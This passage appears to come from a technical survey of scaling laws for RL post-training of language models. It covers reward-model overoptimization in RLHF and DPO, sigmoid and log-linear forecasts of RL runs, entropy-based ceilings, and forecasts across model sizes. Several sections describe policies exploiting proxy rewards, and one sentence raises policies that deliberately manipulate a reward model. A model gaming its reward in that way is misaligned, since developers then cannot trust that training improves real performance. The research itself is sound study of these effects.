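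Gao and colleagues used the RL law to estimate the effect of fresh feedback. If a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the law implies an extra gold reward of βd log k. With the constants above and four stages, that would add about 2.0 at d = 7.4, more than doubling the gain. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expect the result to fail when the stages become too short.

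### Preference optimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they set seven KL budgets by varying τ, the constant that keeps the policy close to its starting point. In place of a gold reward, they used the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

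For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL budget up to a point and then fell, although IPO was affected least. With loose budgets, the models often performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest of the single pass. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant.

The RL law of 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, did about as well as the RL law. The results support using d to measure distance and a curve that rises and falls, but they can't show whether the RL or best-of-n formula is correct. Rafailov and colleagues report how closely the curves fit the observed win rates, so the results are not a forecast.

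The decline probably has a different cause in DPO, which has no explicit reward model. In ordinary RL, the policy writes new responses, and the reward model may score them wrongly because they are unlike its training data. DPO with a fixed dataset doesn't score new responses. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because the DPO loss under-constrains the policy. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, so many different policies can achieve the same loss, including some that have shifted probability to poor responses outside the dataset.

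It also removes a warning sign. A DPO policy has an implicit reward, τ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), whose accuracy is how often it ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, which came entirely from differences between model sizes. The training loss was no more informative, so it can't serve as a proxy for the outcome the way pretraining loss often can.

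The effect of policy size seems to contradict the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, in which the gold reward of two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same distance. This may be because DPO uses the same network as the policy and the implicit reward model. A larger policy is then also a larger reward model, and larger reward models withstood more optimization in the 2022 study. Neither study separates the effect of policy size from that of reward model size in DPO. The fitted constants may also vary with the loss function and hyperparameters.

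### Adding the number of comparisons

The 2022 laws describe how the gold reward changes with the amount of optimization against a given reward model. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. More data raised the gold reward, but α and β did not change with data as cleanly as with reward-model size. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size.

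In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law that includes the number of comparisons. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy can't exceed a bound of order

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, not the S-shaped function in the DPO loss. K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is a sensible answer to the prompt. When p is larger, comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for another. The exact bound has log(1 + 2pM) in place of log(pM).

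The bound follows from the fact that the highest of m independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the current prompt. Because the comparisons give no information about any other response, the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The KL budget also limits the gain, since moving K nats from the starting policy is roughly equivalent to picking the best of e^K draws, which gains at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

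With σ = 1 and an invented p of 0.01, the gain is at most 2.3 with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the bound. At 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats doesn't raise the bound. The practical advice is to increase K with the logarithm of M. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a policy whose gain, for large budgets, is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

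Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They also used exponential tilting, which reweighted the same 8,192 responses to approximate the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty.

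They fitted each series of peaks with a + b·f(M), using four choices of f. For the 0.6-billion proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, R² was:

- 0.992 for √(log M)
- 0.990 for log M
- 0.803 for √M
- 0.571 for M

The last two are clearly wrong in every setting, so returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. The 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies favoured √(log M) when the labels were noiseless, but for the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant. When the labels contained realistic noise, which changed about a third of them, log M fitted slightly better, and fits were generally looser, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963.

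The two curves should fit almost equally well over this range, because they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They separate slowly after that. For another hundredfold increase in data, log M predicts a further gain equal to 74% of the rise already measured, and √(log M) predicts 59%. The fits also leave a and b free, so they test the shape of the bound but not whether σ and p set its height as the theory requires.

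The re-examination confirms one part of the 2022 laws and extends them without replacing them. The limit σ√(2K) explains why the gold reward should at first grow in proportion to d. It also supports a reservation that Gao and colleagues had about their RL formula. The formula's slope is infinite at d = 0, but the limit allows a gain of at most 1.41σ per unit of d. The dependence on M is new. The 600-comparison proxies lie close enough to the fitted curve to suggest that the threshold of 2,000 comparisons was specific to the older models or data.

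The bound does not capture the decline after the peak that the 2022 formulas describe, because it flattens once K exceeds log(pM) and never falls. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder does no harm on average. Real reward models are worse estimates, and the theory has no term for how much worse. Aouad and colleagues also did not test the RL formula, because they reweighted samples instead of training a policy.

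### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

All these laws rely on a model to judge the result, because human comparisons are expensive. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used a larger reward model, and Rafailov et al. used GPT-4. In the example above, stopping RL too late lowered the gold reward by 0.10. If gold reward is on the same scale as in the reward-model formula, people would prefer the better policy's answer 52.5% of the time. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 1,600 human comparisons for a single point on the curve. A gold model can score millions of responses without sampling error, which let Gao et al. reach n = 60,000.

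A gold model may also be easier to imitate than people are, because it is a neural network trained on preference data, like the proxy, and the two may make some of the same errors. If both score confident but wrong explanations too highly, optimization will produce more of them and the gold reward will rise. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer. They also leave out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want, which would be another source of overoptimization. They expect the laws might fail for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

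In the 2022 study, a larger reward model had a smaller β because it matched the gold model better on unusual responses. The results from StackExchange votes give a reason to doubt that β would shrink in the same way for subjective preferences. On the subjective preferences that Wang and colleagues tested, neither a larger reward model nor more data brought consistent improvement. However, those reward models were trained on one community's votes and tested on other people's preferences, and their accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs did improve with both size and data. A developer who collects comparisons from the same people who will judge the policy might still see a regular trend. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to be done.

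For many tasks, developers can now avoid optimizing against a reward model. Wang and colleagues note that rule-based rewards have replaced reward models for much of the work in mathematics and coding, but that reward models remain indispensable for judging subjective qualities.

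## Forecasting a reinforcement learning run from its early part

With verifiable rewards, the developer no longer has to worry about a reward model's errors, and the main constraint is the cost of compute. If the pass rate is still rising slowly halfway through a long run, the developer must decide whether the second half is worth paying for. To do that, the developer needs to forecast from the results so far how much further the pass rate will rise.

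### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues describe the pass rate R after compute C with the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL begins and A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most the run can gain. The rest of the formula, 1/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B), is the share of that gain the run has made after using compute C, and it equals one half when C = Cmid. The exponent B controls how steeply the share climbs from near 0 to near 1. The invented recipes X and Y in the earlier example follow this formula with B = 1.

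Rearranging the formula gives

(R − R₀)/(A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come, and each doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^B. For the longest run in the study, B was 1.70, so each doubling multiplied the ratio by 3.25. The fitted curve reaches half of its gain at Cmid (10,909 GPU-hours), 76% at twice that compute, and 91% at four times.

Pretraining laws are usually power laws, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, with D a constant. When C is much larger than Cmid, the sigmoid approaches this formula, with D = (A − R₀)·Cmid^B. At low compute, the sigmoid flattens out at R₀, while the power law falls without limit.

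Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law and a sigmoid to their longest run, using the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem on every attempt, but this fell to 0.74 when they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the actual pass rate flattened near 0.65. They searched for the sigmoid's ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80, but 0.645 is well inside those limits.

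The sigmoid's estimate is stable partly because the curve is symmetric about its midpoint on a logarithmic compute axis. Once the data extend past the midpoint, how the run sped up largely determines how the fitted curve slows down. If a real run slowed down more gradually than it sped up, the fitted ceiling would be too low.

### The forecasts

Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter policy. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of their mathematics problems at random and trained on the rest. Every 100 training steps, the policy answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve. The forecasts therefore apply to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods that they chose by comparing design options one at a time.

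They made these forecasts by fitting the sigmoid to the early part of a run and then letting the run continue:

- an 8-billion-parameter model with large batches, fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and trained to 100,000
- Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, fitted up to 16,000 and extended to 45,000
- 8-billion-parameter models with standard batches, fitted up to 8,000 and trained to 16,000, including three repeats of ScaleRL and a series of variants that each reversed one design choice

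In each case, the later points lay close to the extrapolated curve. Khatri and colleagues show this in plots but do not report a numerical error.

The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. During that period the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly, though in less stable recipes it can stall or fluctuate. Khatri and colleagues call the cutoff a heuristic. For the longest run, including the early points gave the same A and B. The cutoff removes a larger share of the data from shorter runs. In the standard ScaleRL run, the fitted curve had reached 27% of its gain by 1,500 GPU-hours.

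They estimated the error in A by comparing the three repeats. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treated differences of up to 0.02 as noise. Three runs is a small sample for estimating a spread, and all three used the smaller model and standard batches.

### How much was left to forecast

A forecast is a severe test of a law only if a poor method would have failed it. The simplest poor method is to predict that the pass rate will stay at its value at the end of the fitted data. Another is to extend the curve from that point as a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, keeping the slope it has there. Each method's error can be calculated from the fitted constants, assuming the run followed its sigmoid exactly.

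The calculation also requires a value for R₀, which Khatri and colleagues don't give. In the table, the smaller error in each pair comes from setting R₀ to 0.3, and the larger from setting it to 0.

| Run | GPU-hours, end of fit and end of run | Share of gain reached at each | Error of "no change" | Error of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, large batches | 50,000 and 100,000 | 93.0% and 97.7% | 0.016–0.031 | 0.010–0.019 |
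| Scout | 16,000 and 45,000 | 89.9% and 98.0% | 0.033–0.057 | 0.030–0.052 |
| 8B, standard batches | 8,000 and 16,000 | 90.0% and 97.2% | 0.022–0.043 | 0.015–0.029 |

The forecast for the 100,000-hour run is the best known of these, but it was the easiest to get right because the second half of the run added less than 5% of the total gain. If R₀ was above about 0.22, a forecast of no further change would have been within the margin of 0.02. The Scout run was a better test, because both simple methods would have missed by more than 0.02 even if R₀ was 0.3.

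However, the margin is a strict standard for a forecast within one run, because it measures how much separate runs differ, and here the forecast and the outcome come from the same run. Each point on the curve averages 16,000 responses, so its sampling error is at most 0.004. Differences of 0.016 or more should therefore be visible in the plots, and the close agreement is evidence that the sigmoid describes how these runs flatten.

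When Khatri and colleagues refitted the longest run using all 100,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling A rose from 0.645 to 0.655, which is still within the margin, and B fell from 1.70 to 1.56. Both changes suggest that the run was flattening a little more slowly than the first half implied.

All three fits in the table ended at three to five times Cmid, when about nine tenths of the gain had arrived. Another experiment may have been a much harder test of forecasting. When the policy could write responses of up to 32,768 tokens, progress was slower, with Cmid at 11,272 GPU-hours, and the fitted ceiling was higher. Khatri and colleagues fitted the first half of this run and report that the extrapolation correctly forecast the rest. They give a range of 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours for their larger runs. The second half would account for 23% of the gain, or 0.08 to 0.15 in pass rate, if this run lasted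 30,000 GPU-hours, but only 4% if it lasted 100,000.

The forecasts also apply only to runs that stay stable, because the formula always rises with compute and so can't predict a collapse. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a GRPO recipe after about 6,000. They found that, at standard batch sizes, training usually broke down once the length limit cut off 10 to 15% of responses. In the 8-billion-parameter ScaleRL runs, that share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. A developer therefore needs to monitor this share as a warning sign, as well as the fitted curve.

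An accurate forecast of the held-out pass rate may not predict performance on other problems. In the runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising. The developer of the mathematics tutor might therefore correctly forecast improvement on the company's own problem set but find no improvement on students' exam questions.

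### Why early data may not fix the ceiling

Suppose the developer has to decide much earlier, when C is far below Cmid. Then (Cmid/C)^B is much larger than 1, and the formula becomes approximately

R − R₀ ≈ [(A − R₀)/Cmid^B] · C^B

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only inside the bracket. Early data can determine B and the value of the bracket, but not the ceiling and midpoint separately, because a high ceiling with a late midpoint can give the same value as a low ceiling with an early one.

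Two invented runs with B = 1 show the effect. Run P gains 0.3/(1 + 10/C) and run Q gains 0.6/(1 + 20/C), where C is in thousands of GPU-hours. The bracket is 0.03 for both runs (0.3/10 and 0.6/20).

| GPU-hours | Gain in run P | Gain in run Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 10,000 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 100,000 | 0.273 | 0.500 |

At 100,000 GPU-hours Q has gained almost twice as much as P, but at 1,000 GPU-hours their gains differ by only about 0.001, well below the sampling error of a single evaluation by Khatri and colleagues. The gap reaches 0.02 only at 5,000 GPU-hours, when P is halfway to its midpoint. In practice the developer would need more data than that, because B is also unknown and a slightly different B can explain part of the gap.

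The first sign of a ceiling is that the gain falls short of the approximate formula. At a tenth of Cmid, with B = 1, the gain is only 9% of the total and the shortfall is 9% of that gain, which for run P is less than 0.003 in pass rate. With B = 1.9, close to the fitted value for ScaleRL, both percentages are about 1.2% at the same point, and no practical evaluation could detect the shortfall. The ceiling is harder to detect early on when the curve is steeper, although a steeper curve bends more sharply as it nears the midpoint.

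The necessary length of a trial therefore depends on the recipe. By 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard ScaleRL curve has reached 70% of its gain, but the large-batch curve has reached only 15%. A trial of that length would give a reasonable estimate of the first curve's ceiling but reveal very little about the second's, which is higher. The developer doesn't know Cmid in advance, so a visible bend in the curve is the only safe evidence that a trial has lasted long enough.

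### Sigmoid against straight line

Two Qwen runs by Cheng and colleagues, one trained on mathematics alone and one with some code added, were used to test forecasts from less training. The forecasts used data from the first 200 steps to predict scores up to step 350. The alternative to the sigmoid was a log-linear law, R = R₀ + s·log(C/C₁), where s is the gain for each unit of log compute and C₁ is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. This law has no ceiling, but it has one fewer constant to estimate.

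They measured performance on five public benchmarks: MATH500 and two years of the AIME competition for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding, and ACPBench for planning. The ScaleRL forecasts instead used problems held out from the training set. Forecasts of benchmark performance can go wrong because RL progress is irregular or because progress on the training problems carries over unevenly to other tasks.

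The constants that Cheng and colleagues fitted to steps 1 to 200 imply these forecasts for AIME 2024:

| Training data | Measured at step 200 | Sigmoid forecast for step 350 | Log-linear forecast for step 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.1% | 36.0% | 38.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 46.2% | 45.5% | 54.9% |

With code in the mixture, the sigmoid and log-linear forecasts differ by more than nine points. The sigmoid tracked the later scores better on AIME, MATH500 and ACPBench, while the log-linear law predicted continued improvement that did not happen. This is fairly strong evidence that the scores in this run were flattening.

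The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, but this result is weaker because the two forecasts differ by only 2.2 points on AIME 2024. The benchmark has 30 problems, and with 32 answers to each, sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The difference is too small to establish that the run had no ceiling, or even that its ceiling was far away.

Scores on mathematics benchmarks generally followed the fitted curves. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable, and scores on individual benchmarks varied more than their average. The data can also determine a ceiling poorly, as on LiveCodeBench. For the run with code, the sigmoid's ceiling on that benchmark is 48.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is measured in training steps. The score at step 200 was 36.7%, so the remaining gain would be almost 12 points under the first fit and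 just over one point under the second. For the mathematics run, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 100%, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours.

Coding results are not inherently harder to forecast. When Khatri and colleagues trained one policy on mathematics and code together, the extended run followed the extrapolated curves in both subjects. But they tested on held-out problems from the training sets, while LiveCodeBench is an outside benchmark. The gain on LiveCodeBench was also small, about seven points over the first 200 steps, so ordinary fluctuations hid more of the curve.

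Cheng and colleagues warn against treating A as a long-run ceiling. When they fitted the mathematics run's results on MATH500, A reached 100%, the highest value they allowed, and the midpoint fell near the end of the data. They regard the constants as descriptions of the local trend and say longer forecasts need separate validation. Khatri and colleagues use A to estimate where a run will end up. Their fits support that use better because their data continued well beyond the midpoint.

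### Why both curves fit

Cheng and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 for both laws, but this must refer to scores averaged over the benchmarks, because the fits to single benchmarks, with compute in GPU-hours, had R² values from 0.845 to 0.987. Even an R² above 0.99 would not help to choose between the laws. If the scores in a run have a standard deviation of five points, an R² of 0.99 allows typical errors of half a point, and the two curves can easily be that close to each other.

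A sigmoid with B = 1.5 and a total gain of 20 points stays close to the straight line that touches it at the midpoint. At twice Cmid, the sigmoid has reached 73.9% of its gain and the line 76.0%, a difference of 0.4 points. At half of Cmid, they differ by the same amount in the other direction. A developer with data from only this fourfold range of compute therefore could not tell the two forms apart.

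Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the similarity. In their model, a policy first selects a strategy for solving a problem and then writes an answer using it. They assume that the second step has stopped improving, so progress depends only on u, the probability of selecting a valid strategy. With a single training problem and a very small KL penalty, the rate of progress is

du/dC ∝ [u(1 − u)]²

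The factor u(1 − u) is squared because it enters twice. The reward is proportional to u, and its slope with respect to the log odds of a valid strategy is proportional to u(1 − u), so training moves the log odds in proportion to that slope. A given change in the log odds then changes u in proportion to u(1 − u) as well. Progress is slow when u is near 0, because the policy rarely selects a strategy that earns a reward, and slow again near 1, because little is left to improve.

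Solving this equation gives an S-shaped curve that neither the sigmoid law nor the log-linear law matches exactly. Cheng and colleagues prove that both laws approximate the curve over a limited stretch of training, with an error that shrinks with the square of the stretch's width, measured in u. They extend the result from the training problem to a benchmark by assuming that each test problem shares some features with the training problem and benefits from training on it.

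The log-linear approximation is accurate only over a short range. If u starts at 0.1, a log-linear law drawn through the true curve at u = 0.4 and u = 0.6 is off by 0.6 percentage points at u = 0.5. One drawn through u = 0.4 and u = 0.9 is off by about 8 points at u = 0.75. The sigmoid's error can also grow. Cheng and colleagues say that their error bounds stay below 1% for stretches of up to 30 points, but for one such stretch in their appendix, from 0.65 to 0.95, the bound is 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the log-linear law.

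The theory explains why simple curves fit a stretch of RL training, but it doesn't give a reliable ceiling or match the constants fitted over a whole run. Its equation implies that, late in training, the remaining gain on the training problem shrinks in proportion to 1/C, which corresponds to B = 1. In the ScaleRL runs, the fitted exponents for mathematics were between 1.65 and 2.44. The difference isn't surprising, since real runs use thousands of problems and a more complicated update rule, but it is a reason not to use the theory to extrapolate further than the data allow.

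### Entropy and the ceiling it implies

Another approach to the ceiling leaves compute out of the formula. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, related accuracy to the policy's entropy H, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token, averaged over its responses to training problems. If one token is always certain, H is zero. Roughly speaking, exp(H) is the number of tokens among which the policy is choosing. They found that

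R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants to be fitted. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and since H can't go below zero, the highest accuracy that the formula allows is b − a. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) interprets a as the efficiency with which training converts entropy into performance.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They added no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the fall in entropy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The formula has only two constants, yet it closely fitted curves of more than 200 points.

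Cui and colleagues propose using the formula to predict late accuracy from early measurements. For this purpose, the formula has an advantage over the sigmoid because its end point, H = 0, is known in advance and accuracy is a linear function of exp(H). With invented constants a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.5. Accuracy is 0.171 when H = 0.6 and 0.303 when H = 0.4, and a line through those two points, plotted against exp(H) and extended to H = 0, gives the ceiling exactly. If the second measurement is one percentage point too low, the estimated ceiling falls to 0.475. A similar error in the earlier example with recipe Y lowered the estimated limit from 0.36 to 0.26.

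The formula doesn't include compute, however, so a developer would need a separate forecast of how fast entropy falls to predict how much training the last part of the improvement will take. A forecast made later in a run is also an easier test, as with ScaleRL. On average, over 93% of the improvement had occurred by step 800, so a forecast made then would have covered less than 7% of it.

The implied ceiling also depends on training without any control of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. In one run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level, increasing the bonus while entropy stayed too low and reducing it once entropy recovered. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to about its starting level and fluctuated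 there. The formula predicts constant accuracy when entropy is constant, but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an otherwise similar run without the bonus.

This result doesn't refute the relation, which Cui and colleagues claim only for runs without such intervention. They also obtained better accuracy with two methods of their own that limit the fall in entropy. But the result does mean that b − a is the ceiling of a particular way of training rather than a limit set by the base model and the problems.

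Jin and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy on seven benchmarks. If the formula held on each benchmark, the correlation would be −1, because accuracy would always rise when entropy fell. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, close to zero on AIME 2025 and MATH500, and positive on AIME 2024 (0.42) and a test of instruction following (0.63). How well a developer could have forecast accuracy from entropy therefore depended heavily on the benchmark.

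Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL runs with two batch sizes. Entropy was almost the same at each step in both runs, but the run with larger batches scored much higher on outside benchmarks throughout. Both runs used the same base model and training problems, so a and b must also depend on the recipe. The developer would have to refit them for each run, as with the sigmoid's constants.

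## Forecasting across model sizes and pretraining budgets

A forecast made during a run can't help a developer choose a base model, because by the time the curve bends, the developer has already chosen one and paid for much of the run. To plan a large run from small ones, the developer needs to know how the curve's constants change with the base model's size and amount of pretraining.

### A power law with a size-dependent slope

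Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave the same RL training to seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used both base and instruction-tuned versions and repeated each run three times. The models trained with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, with the same hyperparameters at every size. The outcome was a test loss L, defined as 1 minus the pass rate on 500 held-out problems from the same collection. They fitted

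log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

C is the compute spent on RL, and N is the number of parameters. The slope k(N) is the rate at which RL compute reduces the loss, and E(N) sets the level of the line. K is the value k(N) would approach as models grow, and N₀ is the model size at which k(N) is half of K.

For base models up to 32 billion parameters, the fit gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. These constants imply the following:

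| Parameters | Slope k | Fall in loss for ten times the RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |
| Limit | 0.152 | 30% |

A 25% fall in loss, from 0.60 to 0.45, would raise the pass rate from 40% to 55%. Larger models gain more from the same increase in compute, but this advantage shrinks as models grow. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could train for more steps with the same compute.

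The evidence for a limit is weak. Only two of the seven sizes are larger than 17.4 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues could not test the trend beyond 72 billion. The formula also has no ceiling below a perfect score, so it can describe only the part of a run where the loss is still falling steadily.

The same form fits when D, the number of problems processed, replaces C. Repeated problems helped almost as much as new ones. With D held constant, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about the same loss whether it trained once on each problem or 25 times on each problem in a smaller set. It began to overfit at 100 repetitions.

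### Predicting the 72-billion-parameter model

To forecast across sizes, Tan and colleagues fitted the law to the six smaller sizes and extended it to 72 billion parameters. They report R² values of 0.994 and 0.995 but no separate error for the 72-billion model. Because average losses ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across sizes, an R² of 0.994 still allows a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points.

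The fitted constants allow a rougher check on the slope. A second fit used the early training steps of every model, including the largest. For base models, it gives a slope of 0.114 at 72 billion parameters, compared with the forecast of 0.122. Starting from a loss of 0.60, that difference changes the predicted loss after a tenfold increase in compute by less than 0.01. For instruction-tuned models, both fits give 0.103. The slope forecast was therefore good, although the target was only 2.25 times the size of the largest model used to make it.

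Tan and colleagues give no formula for E(N), so small runs alone don't determine the level of the large model's line. One simple way to estimate it is to extend a power law through the final losses at 14 and 32 billion parameters. For base models, this predicts a pass rate of 61.4% at 72 billion, and the actual rate was 60.7%. For instruction-tuned models, it predicts 67.0% against an actual 61.7%, a five-point miss that would matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for the larger model.

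An alternative formula in the paper's appendix has a similar gap. It assumes that RL can remove a limited amount of each model's loss, λ(N), and that it does so along an S-shaped curve. Fits to the first 30% of each base-model run put λ at 0.07 for 3 billion parameters, 0.33 for 32 billion and 0.31 for 72 billion. The number of problems needed to remove half of that loss varied between about 3,600 and 5,900, with no clear trend across model sizes. To extend the formula to the largest model, the researchers had to estimate both constants from that model's own run.

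The models in the Qwen forecast all come from one family and were trained with one recipe. The same form of law also fitted four Llama 3 models, but with a lower K. The recipe probably matters too, because the best number of responses per problem rose with the compute budget in tests on the 7-billion-parameter models. The law does not cover subjects other than mathematics. After the mathematics training, scores on code and science questions barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

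### Pretraining loss as an input

Parameter count is a crude description of a base model, and Tan's experiment did not vary the amount of pretraining text separately. Shen and colleagues varied model size and the number of pretraining tokens separately, which was feasible because their models learned chess.

They pretrained models at ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on data drawn from 54 billion tokens of human games played online. For the RL experiments, they took 36 checkpoints (saved models) at four of those sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters). They first used supervised fine-tuning to train each checkpoint on synthetic reasoning, possible continuations of the game written out as moves. They then ran RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. The fits below use pass@1 on 554 test puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

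The joint law is

R = f(L_pre) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L_pre is the base model's loss on held-out games, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference compute of 10²⁰ floating-point operations. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain for each tenfold increase in RL compute.

For a given base model, this is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Shen and colleagues derive it by approximating a short stretch of the sigmoid, because most of their runs ended too early to determine the curve's ceiling.

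The fitted level was

f(L_pre) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85 · L_pre)

A base model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 should therefore score 24% at the reference compute, and one with a loss of 0.48 should score 30%. Small differences in loss have a large effect on the predicted score at this end of the curve.

The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the fitted score was 0.93 in absolute value at 10¹⁶ operations of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Part of this increase may come from the fitted lines. Given the batch size, the response limit and a maximum of 5,000 steps, the RL runs of the 20-million-parameter models could not have used more than about 10¹⁹ operations, so their scores at 10²⁰ are extrapolations.

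The slope depended mainly on pretraining tokens, and its correlation with log T was 0.84. Shen and colleagues refitted the law with each model size left out in turn. Across these fits, ten times the tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times the parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. The effect of tokens is therefore fairly well determined, but the effect of model size varies more than threefold depending on which sizes are included.

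This may also help explain the Qwen results. Larger models in a family usually have a lower pretraining loss, so the N in Tan's formula may partly reflect how well each model learned from its pretraining data. An experiment that varies only size can't separate the effect of size from the effect of pretraining loss.

The joint law addresses one part of the argument against scaling laws because its formula includes the base model's loss, size and token count, all of which can be measured. The developer of the mathematics tutor could measure the loss of several checkpoints, run RL on a few that need less compute, and estimate how much RL would improve the rest.

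The method requires losses that are comparable across models. The models must tokenize text the same way and be evaluated on the same held-out text. They should also share their pretraining data, since otherwise loss predicts ability poorly. The chess models met all these conditions, but two base models from different companies usually would not.

### How well the joint law predicts

Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one of the 36 runs, refitting f and g to the other 35, and predicting the missing run's whole RL curve. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the base model's measured loss, and 1.9 points when they predicted that loss from N and T with a pretraining law. The increase makes sense because, near a loss of 0.50, an error of 0.01 shifts the forecast by almost three points. Measuring the loss is therefore better than predicting it when a developer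 already has the checkpoint.

The law predicts the level of a curve better than its shape. Using predicted losses, the median R² for a single run was −0.86. A negative R² means that the forecast fit worse than a flat line at the run's own average. Shen and colleagues point out that some runs were nearly flat, which makes R² unstable, and the flat line has the unfair advantage of knowing the average in advance. Even so, the forecasts are more useful for comparing two base models than for predicting when a given run will improve.

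Leaving out a whole model size is closer to what a developer would do. The typical errors were:

- 1.3 points for the 20-million-parameter models
- 1.6 points for 50 million
- 1.7 points for 200 million
- 4.8 points for 680 million

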